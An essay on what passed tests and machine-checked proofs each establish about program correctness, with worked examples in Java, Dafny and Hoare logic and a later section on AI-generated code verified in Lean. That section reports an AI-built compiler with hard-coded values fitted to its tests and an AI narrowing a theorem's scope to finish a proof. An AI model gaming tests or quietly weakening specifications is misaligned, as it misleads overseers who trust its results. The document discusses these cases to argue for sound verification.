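# Passing Tests and Proving Correctness in Software and AI

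## What a passed test shows and what a proof shows

A program is correct if it does what it should. The two main ways to check this are testing, which means running the program on some inputs and checking the results, and program proof, or formal verification, which means arguing mathematically from the program's text that its results must be right. Testing is as old as programming, and almost all software relies on it. Program proof took its modern form in the late 1960s, and for decades it was so laborious that few people outside research and safety-critical engineering attempted it. The same two kinds of claim now come up about AI systems. People mostly trust these systems because the outputs they checked were good, and some researchers hope to prove something about them. A run of good results and a proof show different things and go wrong in different ways, and the difference is easiest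 to see in a very short program.

### A one-line program and its specification

A program is a text in a programming language that a computer can run to turn inputs into outputs. Before anyone can ask whether it is correct, someone has to write down what it must do, precisely enough to test or prove the program against. That statement is the specification. It normally has two parts: the precondition, which sets out what the program may take for granted about its inputs, and the postcondition, which sets out what must be true of the result. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), gave the pair a notation, P {Q} R, meaning that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. (Whether Q ever finishes is a separate matter, and needs its own argument.)

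Take the absolute-value function, which strips the minus sign from a number, so that 5 gives 5 and −5 also gives 5. In the standard library of the language Java, which the open-source project OpenJDK maintains, the whole body of the function is one line:

`return (a < 0) ? -a : a;`

The function returns −a if a is below zero and a otherwise. A sensible specification would have only the precondition that a is a 32-bit integer. Its postcondition would have two clauses: the result is never negative, and it equals either a or −a. Both clauses are needed. The tutorial *Getting Started with Dafny*, for a programming language with a built-in prover, includes a version of the function that always returns 0, which satisfies the first clause but not the second.

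Most programmers would approve the Java line without a second look, but it is wrong on exactly one input. Thirty-two bits have 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 possible patterns, and two's complement, the usual scheme for signed integers, uses them to represent the integers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Zero takes one of the non-negative patterns, so the most negative number has no positive counterpart. To negate a number, the machine flips every bit and adds one. The most negative number is a one followed by 31 zeros. Flipping its bits gives a zero followed by 31 ones, and adding one turns that back into a one followed by 31 zeros. Java therefore computes the absolute value of −2,147,483,648 as −2,147,483,648. The OpenJDK proposal *add Math.absExact* called this "surprising, but true".

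Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, the help page for an automatic warning about Java code, describes programmers who take the absolute value of a random integer or a data fingerprint to make sure they get a positive number. In very rare cases, the result is still negative.

Whether this is a bug depends on the specification. The Java developers documented that, for this one argument, the function returns the same negative value. The function is correct on all 4,294,967,296 inputs under that description, but wrong on one under the two-clause specification above. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, writes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that nobody proves a program correct, only that it conforms to a specification.

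### What a test can find

The *Software Testing* chapter of SWEBOK, the software engineering profession's guide to its body of knowledge, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite range, to check for the expected behaviour. A test therefore needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys what people use as oracles: a formal specification, an earlier version of the same program, a known relation between outputs, or just the absence of a crash. When none of these works, a person judges the output.

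A good oracle for the absolute-value function is easy to write. It checks the two clauses of the postcondition, using 64-bit arithmetic to avoid repeating the overflow it should catch. But it is just as easy to write a careless oracle that computes the expected answer with Java's own function, in which case every test passes, including the one that should fail.

Now suppose the program gets 5 and returns 5. The tester has learned that on this input, on this run, the output was acceptable. What the user wants is a statement of a different form:

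for every input a that meets the precondition, the output meets the postcondition.

The test result is one instance of that statement. A single failure refutes the statement, but passing tests prove it only if they cover every allowed input.

In the example, a uniformly random 32-bit input has one chance in 4,294,967,296 of being the bad one. A million such tests find the bug with probability 1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^1,000,000, which is about 0.023%, or one chance in 4,300. Even odds would take nearly three billion random tests, and at that scale it makes more sense to try every input. A million passes do support a statistical claim about how rarely the function fails on inputs drawn in the same way, but that claim is weaker than the one above about every input.

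Few testers would work like this. A good one tries 0, 1, −1 and the two ends of the range, and finds the bug in five tests. That works because bugs often occur at the ends of a range, but in a larger program the bad input may not be in a place known for bugs. Wayne describes a more systematic method, in which someone divides the inputs into classes, proves that a function right on one member of a class is right on all of them, and then tests one member of each. The obvious classes here are negative, zero and positive, and −5, 0 and 5 all pass. The method depends on the proof that the members of a class behave alike, and no such proof exists for the negative numbers, because the function fails on −2,147,483,648.

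### What a proof attempt runs into

A proof of correctness is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows. For the one-line function, the proof has two cases. If a is zero or more, the function returns a, which is not negative. If a is below zero, the function returns −a, and the proof must show that −a is not negative. A claim like this, which the proof needs and someone still has to establish, is usually called an obligation. In school arithmetic the obligation is trivial. In 32-bit arithmetic it is false for one value of a, so the proof cannot be completed.

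CppVerify's *Your first verified function*, a tutorial chapter for a small verification tool, works through this case. Without a precondition, the tool rejects the function and reports the offending input, INT_MIN, C's name for the most negative integer. The tool reasons about all values of a at once, so finding this input does not depend on the one-in-four-billion odds.

A failed proof is often less informative than a failed test. *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin* (Blanchard, 2020) applies a widely used C prover to the same function. The prover ran out of time trying to show that −a does not overflow and returned "unknown", so the user had to work out why. Provers can also fail to prove statements that are true. In an example from Wayne, Dafny warned of an error on an empty list at a point in the program where the list could not be empty. A failed proof therefore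 may or may not mean there is a bug, while a failed test with a sound oracle always does. Wayne concludes that a little testing is worth more than a little proving, which seems right for someone who has only an afternoon, but this doesn't change what a finished proof establishes.

A finished proof can contain mistakes, so people now prefer machine-checked proofs. These are written in a formal language and accepted by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules of the logic. The core of the program that does this checking is called the kernel. *The Lean Language Reference*, the manual for one popular checker, distinguishes the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. The kernel determines whether the proof is valid, but a human reader still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended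 meaning.

A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving. *Trust*, a chapter on what Lean users rely on, lists the soundness of the logic, the correctness of the checker, and the underlying hardware and operating system. Anyone who compiles and runs the program also trusts the compiler. The claim that a program is "formally verified" depends on all these assumptions. It means that a machine-checked proof exists that a particular program has a stated property, and it means very little unless both the program and the property are specified.

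### Three ways to make the proof succeed

No function that returns a 32-bit integer can meet the example's specification, because the right answer for the most negative input is 2,147,483,648, which does not fit. A programmer can get a valid proof by changing the code, shrinking the set of allowed inputs, or changing the arithmetic used in the proof, but the programs that run will not be equally safe.

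OpenJDK changed the code by adding absExact, a companion function that raises an error on the most negative input instead of returning a wrong answer, and otherwise returns the absolute value. The postcondition also changes, to allow for the error on that one input. Returning a 64-bit integer would also work, since the missing number fits in 64 bits.

Restricting the allowed inputs requires no change to the code. Blanchard adds the precondition that the input must be greater than INT_MIN, and the prover then accepts everything. The function still misbehaves on INT_MIN, but the theorem no longer covers that input. Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013) write in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, "Nothing is guaranteed when the precondition is not satisfied". The caller is responsible for satisfying it. The C standard also makes the caller responsible. According to the *POSIX Programmer's Manual*,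 if the result does not fit, "the behavior is undefined", so the compiler may produce code that does anything.

Blanchard gives a second function that calls the first. The prover accepts its calls on 42 and −42, but not its call on an arbitrary integer, because that integer might be INT_MIN. Whoever writes the second function must now rule that value out, perhaps with another precondition. That precondition passes the same duty to the next caller, and so on up to the code that reads data from outside, which has to check it. If nobody verified the callers, the bug is still there even though the proof of the first function is valid.

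The prover can also mark an unsafe call as proved. It did this for the call on the arbitrary integer when Blanchard put a call on INT_MIN itself before it. After each call, the tool assumes that the precondition held, which here meant assuming that INT_MIN is less than INT_MIN. Anything follows from a false statement, including the safety of the next call. The tool did flag the bad call, so only someone who looked at the later line alone would be misled.

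Dafny's basic integers are mathematical integers, with no largest or smallest value, so its tutorial gives the absolute-value function no precondition, because the function "is defined for all integers". Dafny proves the function correct, and the proof holds for programs that Dafny compiles, because they store integers at whatever length is necessary. If a programmer copies the same lines into Java, which has 32-bit integers, the proof remains valid for unbounded integers, but the program returns −2,147,483,648 when given that number. A proof can miss overflow even without a change of language. On Blanchard's first attempt, Frama-C proved the C function's whole postcondition, including "never negative", because it checks for overflow only when the user turns that check on.

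In a 1969 paper, Hoare warned that computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic and listed three things a machine might do on overflow. If the program in the example never completes after an overflow, P {Q} R holds, because it concerns only runs that finish. If the machine substitutes the largest number it can represent, the result is 2,147,483,647, which is not negative but is off by one. If the machine wraps around, as Java does, the result is negative. A proof that assumes one of these rules applies only to machines that follow it.

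*Dafny Basics*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, says "Once a program is verified, no further testing is necessary." In *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, the computer scientist John Regehr writes that this would be true if the verification tool and the specification were trustworthy, the specification captured every property of interest, and the unverified layers, such as the compiler and operating system, were trustworthy. The copied Dafny function does not meet the last condition, because the Java integers it uses differ from the integers in the proof.

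### Testing every input

The absolute-value function has only 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, so a test can try them all. Such a test would be certain to find the bad input, and passing it would show that the function is correct for every input. Wayne points out that Dijkstra, famous for saying that testing never shows the absence of bugs, allowed this exception in the same essay. A programmer who tested the printing and re-reading of every 32-bit floating-point number noted in *float test.cc* that the run took 12 minutes on a single thread.

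People who write mathematical libraries routinely test functions on every possible input, and this turns up errors. *RLIBM-32* (2021) presented ten functions, such as exponentials and logarithms, that give the correctly rounded result on every 32-bit floating-point input. The corresponding 32-bit libraries from Intel and from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, did not, although they had been widely used for years. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) also reported exhaustive tests on functions of one 32-bit argument. Functions of two arguments and wider number formats had to be tested with search strategies that sample the possible inputs.

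The numbers of possible values for each argument multiply, so two 32-bit arguments give 2^64 combinations, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, one machine would need about 585 years to try them all. A thousand machines would need about seven months, which is expensive but imaginable. Two 64-bit arguments give 2^128 combinations, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the same thousand machines would need around 10^19 years. Most programs are even harder to test exhaustively, since they read files or text of any length, or behave differently depending on what happened earlier.

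In *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*, Regehr argues that testing every possible input does not prove a program correct. His example is a C function that should return its input unchanged for any value from −5 to 5, but whose body is empty. When he compiled it and tested all eleven inputs, every answer was right, because the input happened to be left over in the place where the calling code looks for a result. When he compiled the same source code with optimisation switched on, the function returned 1,322,972,520 for −5 and 17 or 18 for most of the other inputs.

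A reader objected in the comments that checking every case is a valid method of proof if one is careful about what has been proved. Regehr's post on the four conditions also describes testing all possible behaviours as "a kind of proof by exhaustion", so the two disagree less than the title suggests. The eleven tests showed how one compiled program behaved on one machine on the day Regehr ran it. To turn them into a proof about the C text, someone would have to evaluate each case using a formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what every construct in the language does) instead of a physical computer. Regehr thinks this is quite feasible. The empty function would fail this check immediately because C doesn't define the value it returns.

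### Right answers from a wrong method

The empty function had no method, yet it gave the right answer on every input it was meant for. Smaller sets of tests are even easier to pass. If a function gets 5 and returns 5, it may be computing the absolute value, returning its input, or always returning 5. A function that returns its input passes every test on zero and the positive numbers, which is exactly half of all possible tests. Regehr also raises the possibility of a program that gives right answers only because it relies on a processor fault, such as the division bug in early Pentium chips. Such a program could pass an exhaustive test on the faulty chip and fail on a sound one.

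Outputs alone are consistent with every method that would have produced them, so a tester who wants to conclude more has to know something about the inside of the program. A proof has to work through the program's text, so an attempt to prove the function that returns its input correct fails at the negative case, however many positive numbers the function got right. Testers gain some of this advantage when they read the code first. Someone who has seen that the absolute-value function is one line long, with one comparison in it, knows that it contains no table of stored answers and can reasonably take a few passes as evidence about millions of other inputs. The same passes are much weaker evidence when the tester doesn't know what the program contains.

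## The view that only a proof establishes correctness

If outputs alone cannot reveal how a program works, a case for its correctness has to start from its text. Some computer scientists go further and hold that only a proof can establish a program's correctness, and that testing can only catch mistakes. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1949) asked how one can check a program "in the sense of making sure that it is right" in *Checking a large routine*, a paper he gave at a conference in Cambridge for the launch of the EDSAC computer.

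Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture on the origins of program proof, reproduces much of Turing's answer. It starts with a sum of five four-digit numbers. Someone who has only the grand total must check the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also wrote down the total of each column, the checker can take the columns separately, in any order, and finish with one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to do the same by writing down what must be true of the stored values at chosen points in the program. The checker then confirms that each stretch of the program leads from one true assertion to the next. His example computed factorials on a machine that could add but not multiply. (The printed version of the talk contained several transcription errors, and a corrected one came out only in 1984.)

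Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this a formal method. He attached a statement to every arrow of a flowchart. For each kind of command, he gave a condition to prove, which was that if the statement on the arrow into the command is true, so is the statement on the arrow out. When all the conditions hold, the last statement is true whenever the program reaches it. Floyd also saw that a machine could do much of this. The programmer would label the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the other statements and try to prove the conditions. Dafny and Frama-C work similarly today.

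Two years later Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text and argued against relying on tests. He wrote that a programmer tries a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then "believes that it will always work". He thought everything a program does "can, in principle, be found out from the text of the program itself". If people proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He admitted that proofs would be difficult even for very good programmers and might suit only quite simple designs.

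The best-known argument comes from Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10^16, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Testers can also try only a tiny fraction of the pairs, and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can demonstrate correctness convincingly while treating the mechanism as a black box. He therefore wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

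Larger programs are less likely to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

Alan Perlis disagreed with this view at a 1969 NATO conference in Rome. In the conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970), he argues that much of the complexity of programs is spurious, and that the problem is to isolate the right test cases, not to prove the algorithm. Dijkstra replied that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. Perlis had a point, since five well-chosen tests find the bug in the absolute-value function. But as with Wayne's classes of inputs, only an argument about the program's structure, which is what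 Dijkstra was asking for, can show that no other cases matter.

In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Dijkstra called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent. He advised programmers to develop the proof and the program together, because a proof left until afterwards is an extra burden. But even he did not want a written proof of everything. In the 1970 notes, he proves a simple search loop correct and then admits that "the pomp and length of the above proof infuriate me as well".

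### Hoare's rules

In 1969, Hoare wrote P {Q} R, where Q is the program. People now put the braces around the assertions and write {P} S {Q}, where S is the program and Q is the postcondition (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*). An expression of this form is called a Hoare triple. Hoare gave rules for deriving a triple about a whole program from triples about its parts.

The rule for assignment covers commands such as x := e, which gives the variable x the value of the expression e. Whatever is to be true of x afterwards must be true of e beforehand:

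{P with e in place of x} x := e {P}

For example, if q ≥ 1 is to hold after q := q + 1, then q + 1 ≥ 1 must hold before it, which means q ≥ 0. The reasoning works backwards from the desired result to the condition that guarantees it. Floyd's version worked forwards and was more complicated because it had to keep track of the variable's old value.

For two commands in sequence, the result of the first has to be what the second requires:

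from {P} S1 {R} and {R} S2 {Q}, conclude {P} S1; S2 {Q}

A loop, while B do S, repeats S for as long as the condition B is true. Nobody can say in general how many times that will be, so the rule relies on a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats:

from {P and B} S {P}, conclude {P} while B do S {P and not B}

A loop invariant is a condition P that every pass of the loop preserves. If P is true at the start, it is still true after any number of passes. The loop stops only when its condition B is false, so P and "not B" are both true at that point.

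One more rule allows a proof to use ordinary mathematics. Under this rule, a precondition can be replaced with a statement that implies it, or a postcondition with a statement that follows from it.

### A proof that a division program is correct

Hoare's own example was division by repeated subtraction. With the letters changed, the program is:

`r := a; q := 0; while r ≥ b do (r := r − b; q := q + 1)`

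Here a and b are non-negative whole numbers. To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with r = 17 and q = 0. It subtracts 5 from r three times, leaving 12, 7 and then 2, and adds 1 to q each time. It stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2. The postcondition is that a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

In that run, q·5 + r equals 17 at every stage: 0 + 17, 5 + 12, 10 + 7, 15 + 2. This suggests the invariant

a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0.

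The invariant has to be true when the loop begins. Working backwards from it, we find that the command q := 0 requires a = 0·b + r and r ≥ 0. The command before that, r := a, then requires a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0. The equation is always true, and the precondition includes a ≥ 0.

Next, one pass through the loop has to preserve the invariant. The last command of the pass is q := q + 1, so before it the program needs

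a = (q + 1)·b + r and r ≥ 0.

Before r := r − b, it therefore needs

a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0.

The right-hand side of the equation expands to q·b + b + r − b, which simplifies to q·b + r, so the equation is already part of the invariant. The inequality is equivalent to r ≥ b, which must hold for the program to enter the loop.

The loop rule now shows that when the loop ends, the invariant holds and r ≥ b is false, so a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. The sequence rule joins this result to the two opening commands, which completes the proof. The proof covers every permitted a and b and doesn't require running the program.

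Hoare's version of the proof takes twelve lines, and each line either follows from a rule or is a small fact of arithmetic. Apt and Olderog regard finding the invariant as the essential step. The rules define what an invariant has to do but provide no method for finding one.

Suppose someone types r > b where the loop condition should be r ≥ b. The program still divides 17 by 5 correctly, and goes wrong only when b divides a exactly. For 15 and 5, it stops with quotient 2 and remainder 5. A tester who tried only divisions that leave a remainder would miss the error. In the proof, the loop rule now gives only r ≤ b at the end, which does not imply the required r < b.

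### A loop that never ends

The precondition above allows b to be 0. In that case, each pass through the loop subtracts 0 from r and adds 1 to q, so r stays at least 0 and the loop never ends. The postcondition would require 0 ≤ r < 0, which no number satisfies. The proof is still valid because a Hoare triple applies only to runs that finish, so a program that never finishes satisfies every postcondition.

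This kind of claim, that the result is right if the program finishes, is called partial correctness. Total correctness adds that the program finishes whenever the precondition holds. Hoare wrote that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. His theorem had no precondition except the assumption that the variables were not negative, and he described it as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

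Turing and Floyd had already worked out how to prove that a program terminates by finding a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. In the division program, r is such a quantity. The invariant keeps it at 0 or above, and each pass lowers it by b, so if b is at least 1, the loop can run at most a times. If b is 0, r does not decrease and the proof fails, so the programmer needs to add b > 0 to the precondition. Floyd and Dijkstra both included that condition in their own division examples.

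Turing's factorial program had one loop inside another, and the inner counter restarted on each pass of the outer loop. He therefore combined the counters into a single number, 2^80(n − r) + 2^40(r − s) + k, where r counts outer passes, s counts inner passes and k marks the position within a pass. The outer loop's term is multiplied by 2^80, so each outer pass lowers the number by more than resetting the inner counter raises it.

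A user may care about more than total correctness. The program will eventually give the right answer when it divides the largest signed 64-bit integer by 1, but it needs about 9.2 × 10^18 subtractions, which would take about 292 years at a billion per second.

### What no procedure can decide

With rules this mechanical, one might hope for a machine that takes any program and any specification and reports whether the program meets it. Such a machine is impossible. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, so long as the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. (The theorem does not cover properties of the text itself, such as having fewer than a hundred lines.)

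For example, no procedure can always answer correctly whether a program divides properly for every a ≥ 0 and b > 0. If such a procedure existed, it could be used to determine whether any program M stops on any input x. Given M and x, one can write a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and then divides a by b as above. The new program divides properly if M eventually stops on x, but never reaches the division if M runs forever. The procedure's answer for the new program would therefore settle whether M stops on x, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle that question for every M and x. With small changes, the same construction works for any other property of this kind.

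Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, so an automatic prover that never gives a wrong verdict must leave some programs undecided. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the division proof shows. Floyd found the same limit in programs that search for proofs, which nobody can guarantee will stop "without a fundamental loss of power". He added that people can prove termination for most correct programs.

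Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. To check Hoare's twelve lines, a reader compares each with the rule it cites. A program can do this too, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) presents such checking as what remains of the mathematician David Hilbert's hope for a machine that would settle every statement. In principle, a computer could also find proofs by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one. It would eventually find a proof if one existed, but otherwise it would run forever, and an observer couldn't tell which case they were watching. Practical provers need good guesses, but the source of the guesses matters little because the checker rejects bad ones.

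### Proofs for code that nobody reads

For decades, the usual objection to proving software correct was the labour, which came to half a person-day per line of code for the seL4 operating-system kernel. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to remove that objection and also to make proofs more necessary. Language models were getting good at writing proofs as well as code, and he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

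The main theme of de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) is the need for proofs. De Moura created the proof assistant Lean, so he has a stake in the answer. He argues that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that people stop trying to review it once it is good enough most of the time. Review was unreliable even before AI wrote code. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of review.

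De Moura argues that tests are not enough because an AI can fit its code to them. He reports that a C compiler Anthropic built with AI agents contained hard-coded values that satisfied the test suite. He concedes that tests on freshly generated inputs would probably catch that case, but says a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy. Another example is encryption code whose running time depends on the secret key. The code passes its tests because every output is correct, but an attacker who measures the running time precisely can work out the key. A proof catches this only if the specification covers timing, as the one in his example does. De Moura calls testing and proof complementary, which is milder than Dijkstra's position in 1972, but he still insists that they differ in kind: "testing provides confidence. Proof provides a guarantee."

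There is an obvious worry about letting an AI write the proofs, since it makes mistakes in those too. Kleppmann's reply is "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A person writes a specification.
2. An AI writes a program, along with a text that it offers as a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker goes through the text and accepts only a valid proof.
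4. If the logic is sound, a statement with an accepted proof is true, so the program meets the specification on every input the specification allows.
5. Nothing in steps 3 and 4 depends on how the AI came up with the text. It may have guessed, copied or tried to deceive. A bad proof costs another attempt and does no other damage.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark calls this way of working "vericoding". The human writes the specification and then needs only "a little proof checker".

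The same argument fails for a test suite, even though a test suite is also a mechanical filter on an AI's output. Suppose an AI writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, and the test suite passes one wrong program in a hundred. Over a thousand attempts, the suite passes the correct program and about ten wrong ones, so a program that passes is probably wrong. A checker that never accepts a false proof passes no wrong programs, however many attempts the AI makes. But it may pass nothing, because the AI may fail to prove even the correct program.

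It also depends on the checker being that strict. If the checker has a flaw, the calculation for the test suite applies to it as well, and an AI that makes enough attempts may hit on the flaw without intending to cheat. De Moura guards against this with a kernel of a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit completely, and with independent reimplementations as a cross-check. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone can submit another. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura said that two of the checkers are now verified.

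Step 1 is easier to get wrong than it looks. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert the compression library zlib to Lean and prove properties of the result. The main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original at every compression level, provided the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. According to de Moura, the AI itself chose that limit because it was enough to complete the proof. Anyone who reads the theorem can see the limit, but a proof checker would not flag it, and someone who heard only that "the round trip is proved" would think the proof covered larger files.

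De Moura writes that "A proof cannot be gamed." That is true only of the statement proved. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the same round-trip statement, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, without compressing anything. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to writing the right specification, which he expects to be much easier than writing proofs by hand.

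Later work on the library, now named lean-zip, put the argument into practice. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. When a change broke the proof, the agents had to repair it before the project could accept the change, so no person needed to inspect every version in detail. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, though other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory. The theorem does not cover speed, so each new version had to be run and timed to find out whether it was faster.

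## The view that reliability is measured from behaviour

Many engineers treat reliability as something to measure on a running system, just as the only way to find out how fast lean-zip ran was to time it. A program either meets its specification or doesn't, but its users mostly care how often it fails. Two programs can both be incorrect while one fails every hour and the other once in a thousand years. A failure rate distinguishes them, and also lets engineers compare a program with whatever it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

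Measurement also covers the whole system, whereas a proof covers only the program's text and whatever else someone has described formally. When an aircraft computer runs for a thousand hours without failing, the test includes the compiler, processor, sensors and weather, whether or not anyone modelled them.

### Why software worked without proofs

One of the best-known arguments for this view comes from Hoare (1996), a founder of program proof. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* looked back on twenty years of warnings that unreliable programs would limit the size of software. By crude estimates, professional programmers delivered code with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths involving dependence on computers,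 which attributed only ten or so to software errors, even though hardly any of the software in these examples had been proved correct.

Part of Hoare's explanation is that a good test also checks the methods used to make the product. When an item fails a test in a well-run factory, the engineers examine the whole production line. Hoare thought software tests should likewise expose weak methods and careless teams. If testers plan very severe tests before anyone writes the code, and the program passes them at the first attempt, its programmers probably worked well. This partly answers Dijkstra. The tests still don't show that bugs are absent, but they are some evidence about code they never reached, because the same people wrote it using the same methods.

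Hoare also asked why removing the bugs that show up makes programs much more reliable, when swatting the mosquitoes that bite does nothing about the swamp. He conjectured that a few bugs cause errors right away and a far larger number hardly ever cause any. People use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways, so once programmers have cleared the common paths, customers rarely meet another error. He imagined a mature system whose typical remaining error would not recur for 5,000 years. If customers still found a hundred such errors a year, the code would contain about half a million, and fixing every one they found for a thousand years would remove only a fifth. Users would have little to complain about, even though the program would be hopeless by Dijkstra's standard. Littlewood and Strigini cite some evidence for the conjecture, 1984 data on some large systems in which about a third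 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Programmers also build in protection against bugs they haven't found. Hoare describes programs that check a system's tables and reset suspicious entries to safe values. These programs raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. The occasional lost record goes unnoticed in a telephone exchange, but he would not recommend the technique for air traffic control.

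Hoare still valued proof, although he thought it played "a small direct role" in large-scale programming. He credited the research behind it with improving how people write programs. He recommended proof for the parts of a system that coordinate simultaneous activities, where tests can miss timing errors for years and the errors can then cost millions.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

Most programs treat the same input the same way every time, but they can still have a probability of failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain that the outside world sends a program an unpredictable sequence of inputs, and the program fails when one triggers a fault. The distribution of inputs that a system meets in use is its operational profile, and a failure rate describes a program under a particular profile.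 For example, Java's absolute-value function returns a negative number about once in 4.3 billion calls if its inputs are evenly spread data fingerprints, and never if they are temperatures.

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs all succeed with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A tester who has seen n clean runs can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a record very unlikely. By the usual standard, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

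n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a failure rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs, or roughly 3,000. If one run fails, the same claim needs about 4,740 runs in total.

People call this 95% confidence. It means that a program with a failure rate of one in a thousand or worse has at most a one in twenty chance of getting through 3,000 runs without failing. It does not mean that 95% of the programs that get through are good enough, because if a company tested only bad programs, all the ones that passed would be bad.

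The calculation also assumes that the test inputs follow the operational profile. A tester who picks awkward inputs will find more bugs but can't calculate a failure rate from the results.

Independence is harder to achieve. Three thousand readings from one calm flight are much weaker evidence than readings from 3,000 flights. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". For example, if failures come in bursts, software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to complete a long test without failing.

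The oracle has to detect failures. If it misses half of them at random, 3,000 clean runs support only a failure rate below two in a thousand. If it makes the same mistake as the program, like the careless oracle for the absolute-value function, clean runs provide no evidence about that mistake, however many there are.

Finally, the program has to stay the same. Fixing a bug after a failed run creates a new program, and the fix may have added a worse fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero.

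### One failure in a billion hours

The rule of 3/p requires a great deal of testing when p is very small. The most quoted target, from civil aviation, allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it leaves a chance of about one in ten that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once, and an aircraft has many such systems. The official figure excluded software faults, but they argue that a target derived from an analysis of risk has to cover those faults too. Supporting the target at 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure, which is some 340,000 years.

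Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who begins with no knowledge at all, they put the chance of another t clean hours, after t₀ clean hours already seen, at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is thus an even chance of 1,000 more. An observer who wants an even chance of 10^9 hours without failure must first observe 10^9 such hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone can start with a stronger belief that the system is reliable, but the conclusion will then depend mostly on that belief.

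Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem. Running many copies at once helps, but not enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement, but the improvement slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold.

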